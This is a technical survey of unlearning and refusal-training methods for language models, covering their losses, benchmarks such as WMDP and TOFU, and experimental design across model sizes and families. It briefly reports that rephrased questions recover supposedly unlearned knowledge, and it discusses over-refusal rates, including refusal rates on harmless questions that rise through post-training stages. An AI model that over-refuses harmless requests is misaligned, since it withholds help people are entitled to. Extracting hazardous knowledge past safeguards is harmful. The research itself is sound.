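# How unlearning and refusal training vary across language model families and sizes

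## Unlearning, refusal training and what is compared between models

Unlearning and refusal training are two ways of changing a large language model after its developer has trained it. Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book, details about a private person, or facts that would help someone make a pathogen. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests and leaves the knowledge in place. Researchers usually test either kind of method on one or two models, often with about seven billion parameters, and other people then apply it to models of another size or from another developer. Only testing can show whether it has the same effect on those models.

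### Models, families and fine-tuning

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, mostly stored in large matrices. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they have two sizes, a total count and a smaller active count.

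A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a large amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Further training on instructions and example conversations turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind that people chat with. The recipe is the data, objectives and order of steps used after pretraining. A model family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, is the set of models that one developer releases under one name. Its members usually share an architecture and a recipe and come in several sizes.

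Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model, and nearly all unlearning and refusal training is fine-tuning of some sort. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory in a large model. The common cheap alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, beside it. In the notation of Lizzo and Heck's *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the layer then turns an input $x$ into

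$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the example setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, 256 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory on the 175B model GPT-3. An adapter can only make low-rank changes, so a study that fine-tunes its 7B model in full and its 70B model through LoRA has changed the intervention along with the size.

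### The retrained model as the ideal

An unlearning request comes with a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, the data on which behaviour should stay the same. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define the ideal result as a model trained from scratch on only the retain set, meaning all the data except the forget set. This is the retrained reference model.

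Retraining takes far too much compute to be practical, since all of pretraining has to be repeated for each new request. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors usually cannot access the original training data. Practical methods therefore fine-tune the trained model towards what the retrained one would presumably be like. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) point out in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* that too little fine-tuning leaves the content reproducible, while too much damages performance on unrelated data. Residual knowledge is what the model can still show of the forget set afterwards. Utility loss is the drop in the same model's general or retain-set performance from before the intervention to after it.

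Some benchmarks create a reference model through fine-tuning. Their designers take material that was absent from pretraining, fine-tune one copy of a model on all of it, and fine-tune a second copy on only the part to be retained. Unlearning starts from the first copy, and the second serves as the retrained reference, which takes one extra fine-tuning run. This method doesn't work for knowledge acquired during pretraining, such as virology scattered over a very large number of documents, so a test score has to be used instead of a reference model.

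### The forget losses

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general problem as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is normally the ordinary training loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, with $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ the probability that the model gives to the response. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting is worth in units of retained performance. Most methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

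Gradient ascent takes $\ell_f = \log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, usually with no retain term. Ordinary training raises this quantity, so lowering it reverses ordinary training on the forget set. The loss has no lower bound. Lowering the probability of an answer from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ reduces the loss exactly as much as lowering it from 1 to $10^{-10}$, even though the model has practically stopped giving the answer at $10^{-10}$. Zhang and colleagues show on a toy classifier that the updates keep their full size on examples that are already forgotten. In real models, they saw general performance fall to zero and the output turn to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

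Gradient difference keeps the same forget loss and adds the retain loss, with $\lambda = 1$ in the version that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested in *TOFU*. Training on retained examples partly offsets the effect of gradient ascent on the rest of the model's behavior. But the forget term still has no lower bound, and Maini and colleagues saw models start to produce gibberish after two passes over the forget set, even when the method used retain data.

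Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, puts a floor under the loss:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r),\qquad r=\pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Confusingly, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model *before* unlearning and has nothing to do with the retrained reference. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

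$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it used to be. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a fifty-token answer whose log-probability has dropped by one unit per token. The weight is then about 0.013, so the method has nearly stopped pushing on that example. As $\beta$ goes to zero the weight stays at 1 and plain gradient ascent comes back.

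A floor on the loss is not enough by itself to preserve utility. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on news articles without a retain loss, and each time the score on retained material fell from 55.2 to 0. With a retain loss, NPO kept that score at 40.5. But the model still scored 54.6 on questions about the forget set, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the retrained model, so it kept much of its utility by forgetting less.

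SimNPO starts from an objection to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. NPO measures forgetting from wherever each example began, so an answer that the model barely knew gets pushed down about as far, in relative terms, as one it had memorised. Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias, and their remedy is to drop the reference and average over the length of the answer. The forget loss, which *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives in an equivalent form, becomes

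$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+e^{\gamma+\beta s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $s$ is its average log-probability per token and $\gamma$ is a margin. The loss has the same shape as NPO's, because $-\log\sigma(-t)=\log(1+e^{t})$. The push now depends on how likely the answer is at present, per token. Well-memorised examples get more of it and weakly memorised ones less.

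Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's output and works on its activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer and write $M(t)$ for its activation at token $t$. Their two losses, averaged over the forget and retain texts, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_f}\sum_t\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_r}\sum_t\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\Big],$$

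where $L_f$ and $L_r$ are text lengths in tokens, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ sets how far to go along it. The total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, with $\alpha$ in the role of $\lambda$. Hazardous text comes to produce an oversized vector pointing nowhere in particular, which the later layers can't make much of, while harmless text produces roughly the vectors it did before. Only the chosen layer and the two before it need updating, which makes RMU cheap on larger models. It also gives the user three things to set ($c$, $\alpha$ and the layer), and there is no obvious reason why the values for one architecture should suit another.

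### Refusal training and its two errors

Maini and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the forget-set questions with the answer replaced by some version of "I do not know". This is nearly the same as refusal training in its simplest form. In supervised refusal training, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and fine-tunes the model on them with the ordinary loss. The developer usually mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to decline everything.

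Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. For a harmful request the refusal wins, and for a harmless one the helpful answer does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

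which raises the winner relative to the loser, each measured against the model before this training. Delete the winner's term and, up to a factor of two, NPO is what remains. Older and more elaborate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model to human comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judging with a model's judgements under written principles.

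A refusing model can fail in two ways, and Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define a rate for each:

$$\text{over-refusal rate}=P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmless prompt}),\qquad \text{harmful compliance rate}=P(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{harmful prompt}).$$

Llama-3-8B over-refused when it declined to help plan a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied harmfully when it gave reasons why pregnant women should let their partners decide for them. The harmful compliance rate counts unsafe answers rather than missing refusals, so a model that responds to a harmful prompt with a harmless correction has made no error. Safety training can also reduce general capability, a loss called the alignment tax.

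The usual argument for unlearning over refusal training is that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal training, can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. Li and colleagues make this case for hazardous biology. The argument depends on the knowledge being gone, but *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which just rephrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. Some unlearned models may therefore be closer to refusing models than the definitions suggest.

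### The tests

TOFU contains 20 question-answer pairs, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 fictitious authors. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10%). Because the authors are fictitious, a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning, which makes a retrained reference easy to produce. The forget-quality score is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with that reference, so a high value means that the test does not detect a difference. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and world facts, and it drops towards zero if any one of them does.

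MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and again compares unlearned models with a model retrained without the text to be forgotten. It tests six things: verbatim reproduction, knowledge of the content, traces that reveal what was in the training data, utility, and how well a method handles larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The conference version by Li and colleagues has 3,668 questions, and a revised version has 4,157. WMDP tests knowledge that models learned in pretraining, so it has no reference model retrained without the hazardous data. Researchers usually report WMDP scores alongside scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, to show how much general knowledge a model keeps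 after unlearning.

Both benchmarks offer four choices per question, so random guessing scores 25%, and scores are meaningful only relative to that chance level. Li and colleagues used RMU to lower the biology score of the instruction-tuned model Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. The biology score roughly halved, but RMU removed 32.5 of the 38.7 points above chance, or 84%. A model that scored far below 25% would not have forgotten more, because it must still be able to identify the right answer to avoid it reliably.

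The remaining two tests concern refusal. XSTest matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure to detect models that react to the wording of a request. OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that look dangerous.

### From the test model to other models

The evidence for these methods comes from a few models. Maini and colleagues ran their baselines on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. Lee and colleagues used Llama-2 7B for news and ICLM-7B for books, and left other sizes to future work. Li and colleagues also applied RMU to two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, but didn't run the three competing methods on them because those methods had done badly on Zephyr-7B. Their finding that RMU outperforms the other methods is therefore based on one model.

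The choice of models has changed slowly since then. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) again uses Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares RMU with a newer variant on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, so that pair is a weak test of differences across families. Methods also tend to stay tied to the benchmark they were developed on. Dorna and colleagues note that RMU appeared only for WMDP, and that NPO had one formulation for TOFU and another for MUSE.

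Some evidence already suggests that the choice of model matters. Di Gennaro and colleagues, who call the role of size under-explored, found that larger Qwen2.5 models keep more utility after unlearning, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour is more consistent within model families than between them. Someone who has to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a 32B Qwen model, but has few results except those from Zephyr-7B, needs to know how far those results apply. The methods might rank the same on both models but need different settings, or they might remove the knowledge from both but reduce utility by quite different amounts.

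## Choosing models so that size and family can be told apart

Suppose someone runs RMU on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the Llama model loses two points of MMLU while the Qwen model loses five. The larger drop may be due to the Qwen model's size or to its family. This experiment can't separate the two explanations because the models differ in both size and family, and each of those differences comes with others.

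### What else changes

The most obvious difference between families is their pretraining data. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team trained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, including synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. Meta trained Llama 3 on a different collection, so the two families probably contain different amounts of biology knowledge before unlearning. They also tokenize text differently, so a loss averaged over tokens, like SimNPO's, is on a slightly different scale in each family, even for the same answer.

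Staying within one family removes only some of these differences. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens amount to 60,000 per parameter for the 0.6B model and about 1,100 for the 32B. Google DeepMind trained its larger Gemma 3 models on more text, with 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model and 14 trillion for the 27B, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The number of tokens per parameter still falls from 2,000 to about 520. A series can have the same total number of tokens at every size or the same number per parameter, but not both.

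Distillation trains a small model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. All Gemma 3 models were distilled during pretraining. Qwen3 used distillation after pretraining, and only for the smaller models, so its smaller and larger models were trained differently. This could matter for unlearning because distillation may affect facts and skills unequally. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports such an imbalance for a late stage of pretraining. If a small model recalls fewer facts as a result, it has less to unlearn.

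Architecture doesn't scale smoothly with size within a model family. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so RMU at layer 7 acts about a fifth of the way through the 3B model and a quarter of the way through the 7B model. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have the same number of layers and attention heads, but the 4B model uses one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score the next token, while the 8B model uses a separate matrix for each. Fine-tuning the shared matrix therefore changes both steps in the 4B model.

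Post-training also affects how often a model refuses. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. With the same size and pretraining throughout, OLMo-3-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

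They also compared size with what they call the safety tax, the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on benign ones. Over 17 models the rank correlation was 0.169 (p = 0.517), and they concluded that the recipe rather than parameter count drives refusal. The comparison of stages is good evidence that the recipe matters, but the correlation is weaker evidence that parameter count doesn't, because it pools several families. Refusal could rise with size within each family and the pooled correlation could still be close to zero, if one family's small models refuse a lot and another family's large models refuse little.

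### The candidate series

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks for a series of five or more model sizes, the largest about a hundred times the smallest, all trained on the same data in the same way. The series also needs base checkpoints, so that researchers can apply the same procedure to every model.

Pythia is the best fit for isolating the effect of size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints of each. The learning rate still differs, falling about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. They also trained a second copy of every model on the same data with near-duplicates removed. Comparing the copies helps show how repetition affects the unlearning of memorised passages, although the second dataset is smaller and was used for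 about one and a half passes. Pythia's main drawback is that its models are weak by current standards, as they were trained on less than a hundredth as much text as Qwen3.

Qwen2.5 has the widest range of sizes of the modern dense series. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version, and a pretraining dataset of 18 trillion tokens. The sizes in a series are not always trained on the same data, so this is worth checking. In the previous generation, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the 0.5B model was trained on a more loosely filtered dataset of 12 trillion tokens and the other dense models on 7 trillion.

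Qwen3 has six dense sizes from 0.6B to 32B, but Canale notes that the 32B model has no base release. Qwen3's architecture is close to Qwen2.5's, with small changes to the attention layers, so comparing the two mostly tests the newer data and recipe. Gemma 3 has four sizes (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), all of them distilled, so at least the use of distillation doesn't vary with size. Llama 3 has 8B, 70B and 405B models and is mainly useful for adding larger sizes to the comparison.

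OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in few sizes, but its training data is open, so researchers can check whether the data included the forget set or the test questions. OLMo-3 also has checkpoints at both 7B and 32B for the base model and each of three later training stages. This makes it the best of these series for separating the effects of the training recipe from those of other factors.

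Newer models are often worse for separating the effects of size and family. Llama 4 switched to mixture-of-experts models, and Scout and Maverick have 109B and 402B total parameters but 17B active in both. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has small dense models, but the base versions listed in besthub.dev's *Qwen3.5 Small Models Unveiled* (0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B) span only about one order of magnitude. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* also describes the series' new architecture as a hybrid. In the 9B model, three out of four layers use linear attention instead of ordinary attention, so a layer setting from Qwen3 may not carry over.

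Qwen4 gives researchers outside Alibaba few sizes to compare so far. Alibaba has kept the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max closed, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). The first open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on December 4, 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Researchers who need matched sizes still use older models. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (November 2026) uses Qwen3 pairs up to 32B and a Qwen2.5 pair at 32B and 72B.

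### Base or instruction-tuned

Experiments on how refusal training depends on size should start from base models. An instruction-tuned model has already had its developer's refusal training, so an experiment that trains it again measures only what the second round adds. Base models are also the better default for unlearning knowledge from pretraining, because an instruction-tuned model may refuse an open-ended question about a pathogen, and a careless grader will count the refusal as forgetting.

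Instruction-tuned models are the right choice for studying models that people use, or an intervention that changes existing refusals. A reasonable compromise is to run the experiment on base models across the whole size range and repeat it on the instruction-tuned versions of two sizes. The training data needs a small change between base and instruction-tuned models. For example, Gemma 3's base and instruction-tuned versions end their output with different tokens, and the fine-tuning data has to include the right one.

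The word "base" in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model has only been pretrained. Qwen calls Qwen3.5-9B-Base a pretrained-only model but also lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". Qwen had also already trained the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. One user asked Qwen to clarify whether the checkpoint had received any instruction tuning or safety training. It is sensible to measure every base model's refusal rate before training it.

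### Three ways to measure size

Model size is usually measured by parameter count, which can include or exclude embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. Embeddings make up 30% of Gemma 3's 1B language model and 5% of the 27B. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding them, which makes Pythia's largest model about 600 times the size of its smallest, compared with 170 times with embeddings included. The choice can noticeably change a result. In one of Canale's fits, it moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.45.

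Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. All Pythia models are trained on the same number of tokens, so a scaling exponent is the same whether it is measured against parameters or compute. In Gemma 3, the 27B model has 27 times the parameters of the 1B and was trained on seven times the tokens, so it took 189 times the compute. A quantity that grows in proportion to parameters between those two sizes therefore grows only as compute to the power ln 27 / ln 189 = 0.63. This compute estimate leaves out the teacher model used for distillation.

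A capability score, the untouched model's result on some general test, is the most direct way to compare families, but it depends on the test. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes Qwen3 base models as comparable to Qwen2.5 models of about twice the size. But on MMLU, Qwen3-32B scores 83.6%, almost the same as Qwen2.5-32B (83.3%) and below Qwen2.5-72B (86.1%). On the harder MMLU-Pro, it scores 65.5%, well above both. The test used to measure capability should also be different from the one used to measure utility loss. Otherwise, a model that scored high by chance before the intervention will look both more capable and more damaged. If one family is more capable because of better training data, comparing models at equal capability also removes part of the family effect.

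Mixture-of-experts models can rank very differently by parameter count, training compute and capability. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30B parameters, of which 3B are active. Counting only the active ones, its training compute was about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, less than the 8.6 × 10²³ of the dense Qwen3-4B. But the Qwen Team found that its mixture-of-experts base models perform about as well as dense ones with five times the active parameters, which would put this one near Qwen3-14B. Canale therefore recommends placing dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same axis by compute or capability, not parameter count. Since compute and capability can differ this much, it is safest to fit the trend on dense models and plot mixture-of-experts models as separate points.

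Even the total parameter count can be unclear. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (Faisal, 2026) reports 35B main parameters, 3.8B of them active, plus another 20.5B in embeddings for short sequences of tokens. The total is 35B or about 55B, depending on whether those embeddings are counted.

### Leaving out models that are too weak

A model has to show a behaviour before an intervention can change it, so a competence screen tests the unmodified models and drops the sizes that fail. Canale gives the example of a 70M base model, which can't meaningfully be sycophantic (agree with users just to please them). The main experiment's rule was to fit a trend only with at least five sizes. Only three of five Qwen3 sizes passed the sycophancy screen, so Canale did not run the sycophancy test on Qwen3.

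For unlearning, the natural screen is to include only models that score clearly above chance on the forget target. A model that scores 28% on WMDP's 3,668 questions is three points above chance, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points either way. If unlearning lowers the score to 26.5%, it has nominally removed half of the above-chance score, but the change could be noise. Pythia would probably fail this screen at most sizes, so it is better suited to TOFU-style tests, in which the model is first fine-tuned on the facts to be forgotten. Refusal tests also need a screen, because a small base model that answers everything with gibberish has neither refused nor complied.

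Two model sizes can differ even if both pass the screen. Biderman and colleagues found that late in training, Pythia models of 2.8B and above did better on tasks whose terms were more frequent in the pretraining data, while smaller models mostly lacked this pattern. Unlearning rare facts might therefore give different results from unlearning common facts in a 7B model but not in a 1B one. The screen should use different questions from the main test, for the same reason as the capability score, and its threshold should be set in advance.

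### How many sizes a trend needs

If a quantity is proportional to size to the power $a$, its logarithm is a straight line in the logarithm of size, with slope $a$. The precision of that slope depends on the number of sizes $m$, on how many factors of ten (decades, $R$) they span, and on $\sigma$, the typical scatter of the points around the line. For evenly log-spaced sizes, the 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate by

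$$h=\frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}},\qquad S_{xx}=(R\ln 10)^2\,\frac{m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}.$$

$S_{xx}$ is the sum of squared distances of the log-sizes from their mean. The factor $t_{m-2}$ comes from Student's t distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating $\sigma$ from the same few points.

For five sizes evenly spaced on a log scale and spanning a factor of 100, $S_{xx} = 4.605^2 \times 30/48 = 13.25$ and $t_3 = 3.18$, so $h = 3.18\sigma/3.64 = 0.87\sigma$. The sizes 1B, 3B and 8B span a factor of 8. Treating them as evenly spaced on the same scale gives $S_{xx} = 2.079^2 \times 12/24 = 2.16$ and $t_1 = 12.71$, so $h = 12.71\sigma/1.47 = 8.6\sigma$.

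If each measurement is off by about 20% ($\sigma = 0.2$), five sizes give the exponent to within 0.17 and three sizes to within 1.7. An estimate of 0.5 from three sizes would therefore be compatible with anything from −1.2 to 2.2. The range is this wide mostly because $t_1$ is large, since three points leave only one degree of freedom to estimate the scatter. For three sizes to give the exponent to within 0.1, the scatter would have to be about 1%.

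The same formula gives a quick comparison of the series:

| Dense models | Number of sizes | Decades | 95% half-width |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | 8 | 2.2 | 0.51σ |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | 7 | 2.2 | 0.59σ |
| Qwen3 base, 0.6B to 14B | 5 | 1.4 | 1.3σ |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | 4 | 1.4 | 1.8σ |
| Llama 3, 8B to 405B | 3 | 1.7 | 4.6σ |
| OLMo-3, 7B and 32B | 2 | 0.7 | none |

Utility loss can be zero or negative, so it doesn't always have a logarithm. Fitting the loss itself against the logarithm of size avoids this problem, with $\sigma$ in percentage points. The slope is then the change in loss, in percentage points, each time size grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

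### Seeds, local slopes and preregistration

A seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data or RMU's random direction. Canale's sycophancy experiment shows that relying on one seed can mislead. At 72B, the single planned run needed 2,048 to 4,096 training examples to reach its target, far more than the 32B model, but two more seeds needed only 128 to 256. The apparent steep rise at the largest size came from one unlucky run. Large models tend to get the fewest seeds because they are expensive to train, yet their results have the most influence on the slope.

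However, more seeds can't replace more sizes, and thirty runs on three models still cover only three sizes. Extra seeds average out randomness in training, but part of $\sigma$ comes from the models themselves, such as the irregular layer counts in Qwen2.5.

A fitted line can also hide a bend, which the local slope between neighbouring sizes, $\ln(y_2/y_1)/\ln(N_2/N_1)$, helps to reveal. Suppose $y = N^{0.2} + 0.1N$, with $N$ in billions. Then $y$ is 1.1 at 1B, 2.6 at 10B and 12.5 at 100B, so the local slope rises from 0.37 to 0.68. Extending the line through the first two points would predict about 6 at 100B, half the true value. Canale proves that for any sum of power laws with positive weights and different exponents, a fit on small models predicts too little at larger sizes. Falling slopes or changes of sign suggest something else, such as $y$ levelling off. Local slopes are noisy, though.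 Between 7B and 14B, a scatter of 0.2 in $\ln y$ gives the slope a standard error of about 0.4, so one odd value is weak evidence.

These choices leave room to pick a favourable answer. Three size axes, with or without the smallest model, and with or without counting embeddings on the parameter axis, already give eight slopes from the same runs. Preregistration means publishing the models, axis, screen, seeds and analysis before seeing the results, though later changes are still allowed. Canale added the two 72B seeds after seeing the results, recorded this as a deviation, and reported the fit that includes them next to the registered one.

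### A grid that separates the two

The solution to the problem with the 8B Llama and the 14B Qwen is to have several sizes in each family and several families at similar sizes. Twenty base models would cover this well:

| Size band | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | OLMo-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 0.5B | 0.6B | | | |
| 1B to 2B | 1.5B | 1.7B | 1B | | |
| 3B to 4B | 3B | 4B | 4B | | |
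| 7B to 8B | 7B | 8B | | 8B | 7B |
| 12B to 14B | 14B | 14B | 12B | | |
| 27B to 32B | 32B | | 27B | | 32B |
| 70B to 72B | 72B | | | 70B | |

Each column shows the effect of size within a family, and each row compares families at about the same size. The analysis can fit

$$\ln y = \mu_f + a\ln N + \varepsilon,$$

where every family $f$ has its own level $\mu_f$ and all share the slope $a$. Differences between families then can't pass for an effect of size. If the families really do share a slope and have similar scatter, the twenty models give its half-width as about 0.37σ, better than any single series. Whether they share it is worth testing first, by letting Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have separate slopes. If those differ clearly, there is no general effect of size to report, only one for each family.

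The grid can't show which factor makes one family different from another. Individual factors can be studied by comparing OLMo-3's four training stages, which differ in training after pretraining but share the same size and pretraining, and Pythia's two copies, which differ in how much repetition their training data contains.

Few groups can run twenty models with three seeds each, let alone tune the intervention separately for every one. The smallest useful version has four models: Qwen2.5-7B and 72B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. It shows whether going from about 7B to about 70B changes the result in the same direction in both families, but it can't establish a scaling exponent.

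## Tuning the intervention for each model

When an unlearning method is tested on all twenty models in the grid, giving each model the same amount of tuning and letting the settings differ is fairer than using identical settings. Identical settings come from tuning on one particular model, usually a 7B one, and may suit other models badly. If a 32B model then forgets less, the reason may be its size or a learning rate that is too low for it.

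In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that changing a shared learning rate can reverse which unlearning method does better. They unlearned real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits from two vision-language models, which take images as well as text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they compared RMU with KL Min, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on retained examples. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU did clearly better and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL Min did much better than RMU. By their count, five of eight earlier multimodal benchmarks had used one configuration for every method. Their example compares two methods on one model, but a shared setting can mislead in the same way when one method is used on two models.

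### Learning rate and number of steps

The best learning rate probably depends on model size. The common Adam optimiser changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. A neuron with 8,192 inputs adds up twice as many of these changes as one with 4,096, so its output can move about twice as far.

The best learning rate also differs between models of similar size. For LLMU, a variant of gradient ascent, Chew and colleagues tried the same four rates on both models and chose $5\times10^{-5}$ for LLaVA-1.5-7B and $2\times10^{-5}$ for Qwen3-VL-8B. The range that works can be narrow. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer "I don't know" to questions about fruits, rates of $10^{-5}$, $5\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ left its accuracy on the forget set essentially unchanged after eight epochs (passes over the data), but $2\times10^{-4}$ worked. Someone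 who reused $10^{-4}$ from another model might have concluded that Qwen3-VL resists unlearning.

The best learning rate differs even more between methods. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, tuned several methods on the 3.8B model Phi-3-mini and found that the best rate was about 22 times higher for NPO ($2.6\times10^{-5}$) than for gradient difference ($1.2\times10^{-6}$).

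The number of training steps matters as well as the learning rate, and two models trained for the same number of epochs can take different numbers of steps. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) used a batch size of 32 for Phi-1.5 and 16 for Llama-3.2-3B. With 400 forget questions, twenty epochs take about 250 steps for Phi-1.5 and 500 for Llama.

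The right number of steps also depends on where the knowledge came from. Chew and colleagues ran NPO with identical settings on real landmarks and faces and on fictitious ones that they had first fine-tuned the model on. The fine-tuned knowledge mostly disappeared within the first epoch, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. They also prove, under strong assumptions about how retained performance falls off around the original weights, that removing pretrained knowledge always reduces retained performance, whereas fine-tuned knowledge can in principle be removed without this loss because the weights from before the fine-tuning still exist. A schedule tuned on TOFU may therefore be too short for WMDP.

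### Retain weight

Scholten and colleagues varied the retain weight $\lambda$ on Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-12B using their method, partial model collapse. It samples several answers to each forget question from the model, then fine-tunes the model on the answer least like its original one. On all three models, a larger $\lambda$ generally preserved more utility and removed less knowledge.

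The direction of the effect carries over, but a good retain weight may not, because the weight is only meaningful relative to the scale of the forget loss. In their main comparison, Scholten and colleagues searched retain weights from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO but from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO.

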